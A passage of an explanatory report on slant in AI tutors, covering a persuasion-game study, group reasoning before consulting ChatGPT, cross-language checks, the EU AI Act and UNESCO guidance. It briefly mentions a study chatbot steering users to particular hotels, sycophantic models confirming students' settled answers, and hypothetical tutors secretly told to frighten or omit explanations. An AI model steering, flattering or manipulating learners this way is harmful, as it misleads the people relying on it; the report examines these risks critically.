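The hotel results are harder to interpret. Players rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than the other group did, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that players had learned to tell ethical persuasion from unethical persuasion. But the chatbot was still steering them towards particular hotels. This scenario is the closest of the three to a history tutor that lists one explanation first, so it would be worrying if the game made people trust that sort of influence more.

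### Thinking together before asking AI

Teachers can try to make students less reliant on a model's first answer. Qadir and Khan (2026), in *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence*, propose that students reason in groups before they consult AI, so that they bring up local knowledge before the model has framed the question. The researchers tried this in two engineering courses at Qatar University, over two 50-minute sessions.

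In the course on computer networks, students discussed the ethics of the internet. They wrote questions in pairs and sorted them in groups of four or five before asking ChatGPT to summarise several perspectives on one of the questions. Each group then drew a diagram that went from technical facts to questions of power and fairness, and asked ChatGPT what was missing from the diagram.

Of the 140 students who filled in a questionnaire, half preferred group work with AI to the other ways of studying, and 29% preferred using AI alone. Nine in ten thought the timing of AI use mattered at least sometimes. One student noticed that ChatGPT's examples of internet shutdowns included Iran and Turkmenistan but not Gaza. The method should help students catch such omissions, although this student might have caught this one anyway.

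Qadir and Khan tried the method without a control group, and they asked students for their opinions of the sessions but didn't measure what the students learned. They argue that the method reduces cultural bias but haven't really tested that claim. A proper test could randomly assign some groups to ask AI first and others to reason first, then count how many explanations in their final essays had not come from the model.

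The method could also backfire. A group whose members all went to similar schools may share the same gaps, and a confident student may dominate the discussion. A sycophantic model may also confirm an answer that students have already settled on. This should be less likely if they ask the model what they have missed, as the students in Qatar did.

### Asking again in another language or another model

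A student can also look for a slant by asking the same question in two languages. This works well when the answers contradict each other, as they sometimes do for political questions in Chinese and English, but it is less useful for finding out what people in another country think. In the trial by Wedgwood and colleagues, changing only the language moved the models' answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 1, but on average brought them no closer to the answers of people who speak that language, except slightly for Gemini. A Spanish answer may therefore differ from an English one without being closer to what Mexicans think.

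Asking several models has a similar weakness. The five that Eren and colleagues tested came from three American companies, and when the prompt didn't name a country, their answers all fell in the same part of the values map. If the models also leave out the same explanations, asking all five won't help a student find them, and the matching answers may make her more confident that nothing is missing.

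Neither study involved students, so we can't tell whether students would notice differences between answers or know what to do about them. A local newspaper or a grandparent may be a better second source than another chatbot, which is more likely to draw on the same documents as the first.

### What European law bans

The European Union has banned harmful manipulation by AI since February 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists it among nine prohibited practices in the law of that name. Article 5 of the Act sets out several conditions, all of which have to be met:

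1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

GPT-4o's default summaries of the Seattle strike would almost certainly be legal under this test. Nobody slanted them on purpose, the average reader's opinion moved by a tenth of a point, and no reader made a harmful decision as a result. The Act doesn't require intent to harm, but it does require a manipulative technique and significant harm, and the summaries involved neither.

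A deliberate slant could also escape the ban, because the threshold of significant harm suits fraud better than a gradual narrowing of what people know about. If a company secretly told a tutor to frighten school leavers into borrowing money for a worthless course, the ban would probably apply. If a ministry secretly told a tutor to leave out one explanation of a strike, a court might find the instruction deceptive, but pupils would struggle to show that it had done them significant harm.

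A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including their age. It also applies only when the harm is significant, but the Act's preamble mentions harms that accumulate over time. This gives pupils a slightly better case. They would still need evidence that small shifts add up over years of schooling, and the experiments so far are too short to provide it.

### Schools as a high-risk setting

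The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission, these include AI in education that may determine someone's access to education or the course of their working life, such as software that scores exams. Annex III of the Act also covers systems that evaluate what students have learned, including those that use the results to steer later learning. The stricter rules would probably apply to a tutor that marks pupils' work and uses the marks to choose their next lesson, but probably not to a general chatbot that explains the causes of a war, although the chatbot may have more influence on what a pupil believes about the war.

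For systems that do count, Article 10 requires developers to check their data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination or affect fundamental rights, and to take account of where the system will be used. This would clearly apply to a marking tool that gives lower marks to essays by girls. Someone could also argue that a tutor trained mainly on American examples doesn't suit a school in Croatia, but the rule has no specific requirement for how many explanations of a strike a pupil should see.

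These rules don't apply yet. An amending law postponed them, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) give the dates that matter most for learners:

| Date | What changes |
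|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on harmful manipulation and on emotion recognition in schools begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | Authorities begin enforcing the bans and the rules for general-purpose models, and chatbots must tell users that they are AI |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules begin to apply to education |

The duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI may do little about slanted answers. Fan and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't reliably make them less persuasive, and most students who open ChatGPT already know it is AI.

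The rules for general-purpose models could help more. Xinhua reports that developers must publish summaries of the content they train on, and that those with the most advanced models must also address the risk of harmful manipulation. A school could learn from a summary that a model was trained on very little text in its pupils' language. Summaries would be less useful for finding state propaganda, because most copies of Chinese state media in the open training data were on websites other than the state outlets' own.

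### UNESCO's guidance

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, comes closer to addressing an unintended slant. Its *Guidance for Generative AI in Education and Research* (2023) recommends that governments stop systems from promoting dominant languages or cultural norms and require developers to include local and indigenous languages in their training data. It also encourages teachers and students to look for opinions that a model leaves out. An AI tutor could fall short of these recommendations even if nobody intended it to and no pupil had proved any harm.

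But the guidance isn't binding, and it gives no method for measuring whether a model promotes a dominant culture. More text in a language may not be enough either, because much of that language's web text may come from one government. And the Polish model improved for Americans only by getting worse for most of the Chinese groups.

UNESCO's *AI and the future of education* (2025), a collection of essays by outside experts, adds that unequal access to AI helps determine whose knowledge, values and languages dominate the systems used in education. About a third of the world's population is still offline. People who can't use these models write very little of the text that later models will be trained on, so a better prompt or a new European law won't add their knowledge to an AI tutor.
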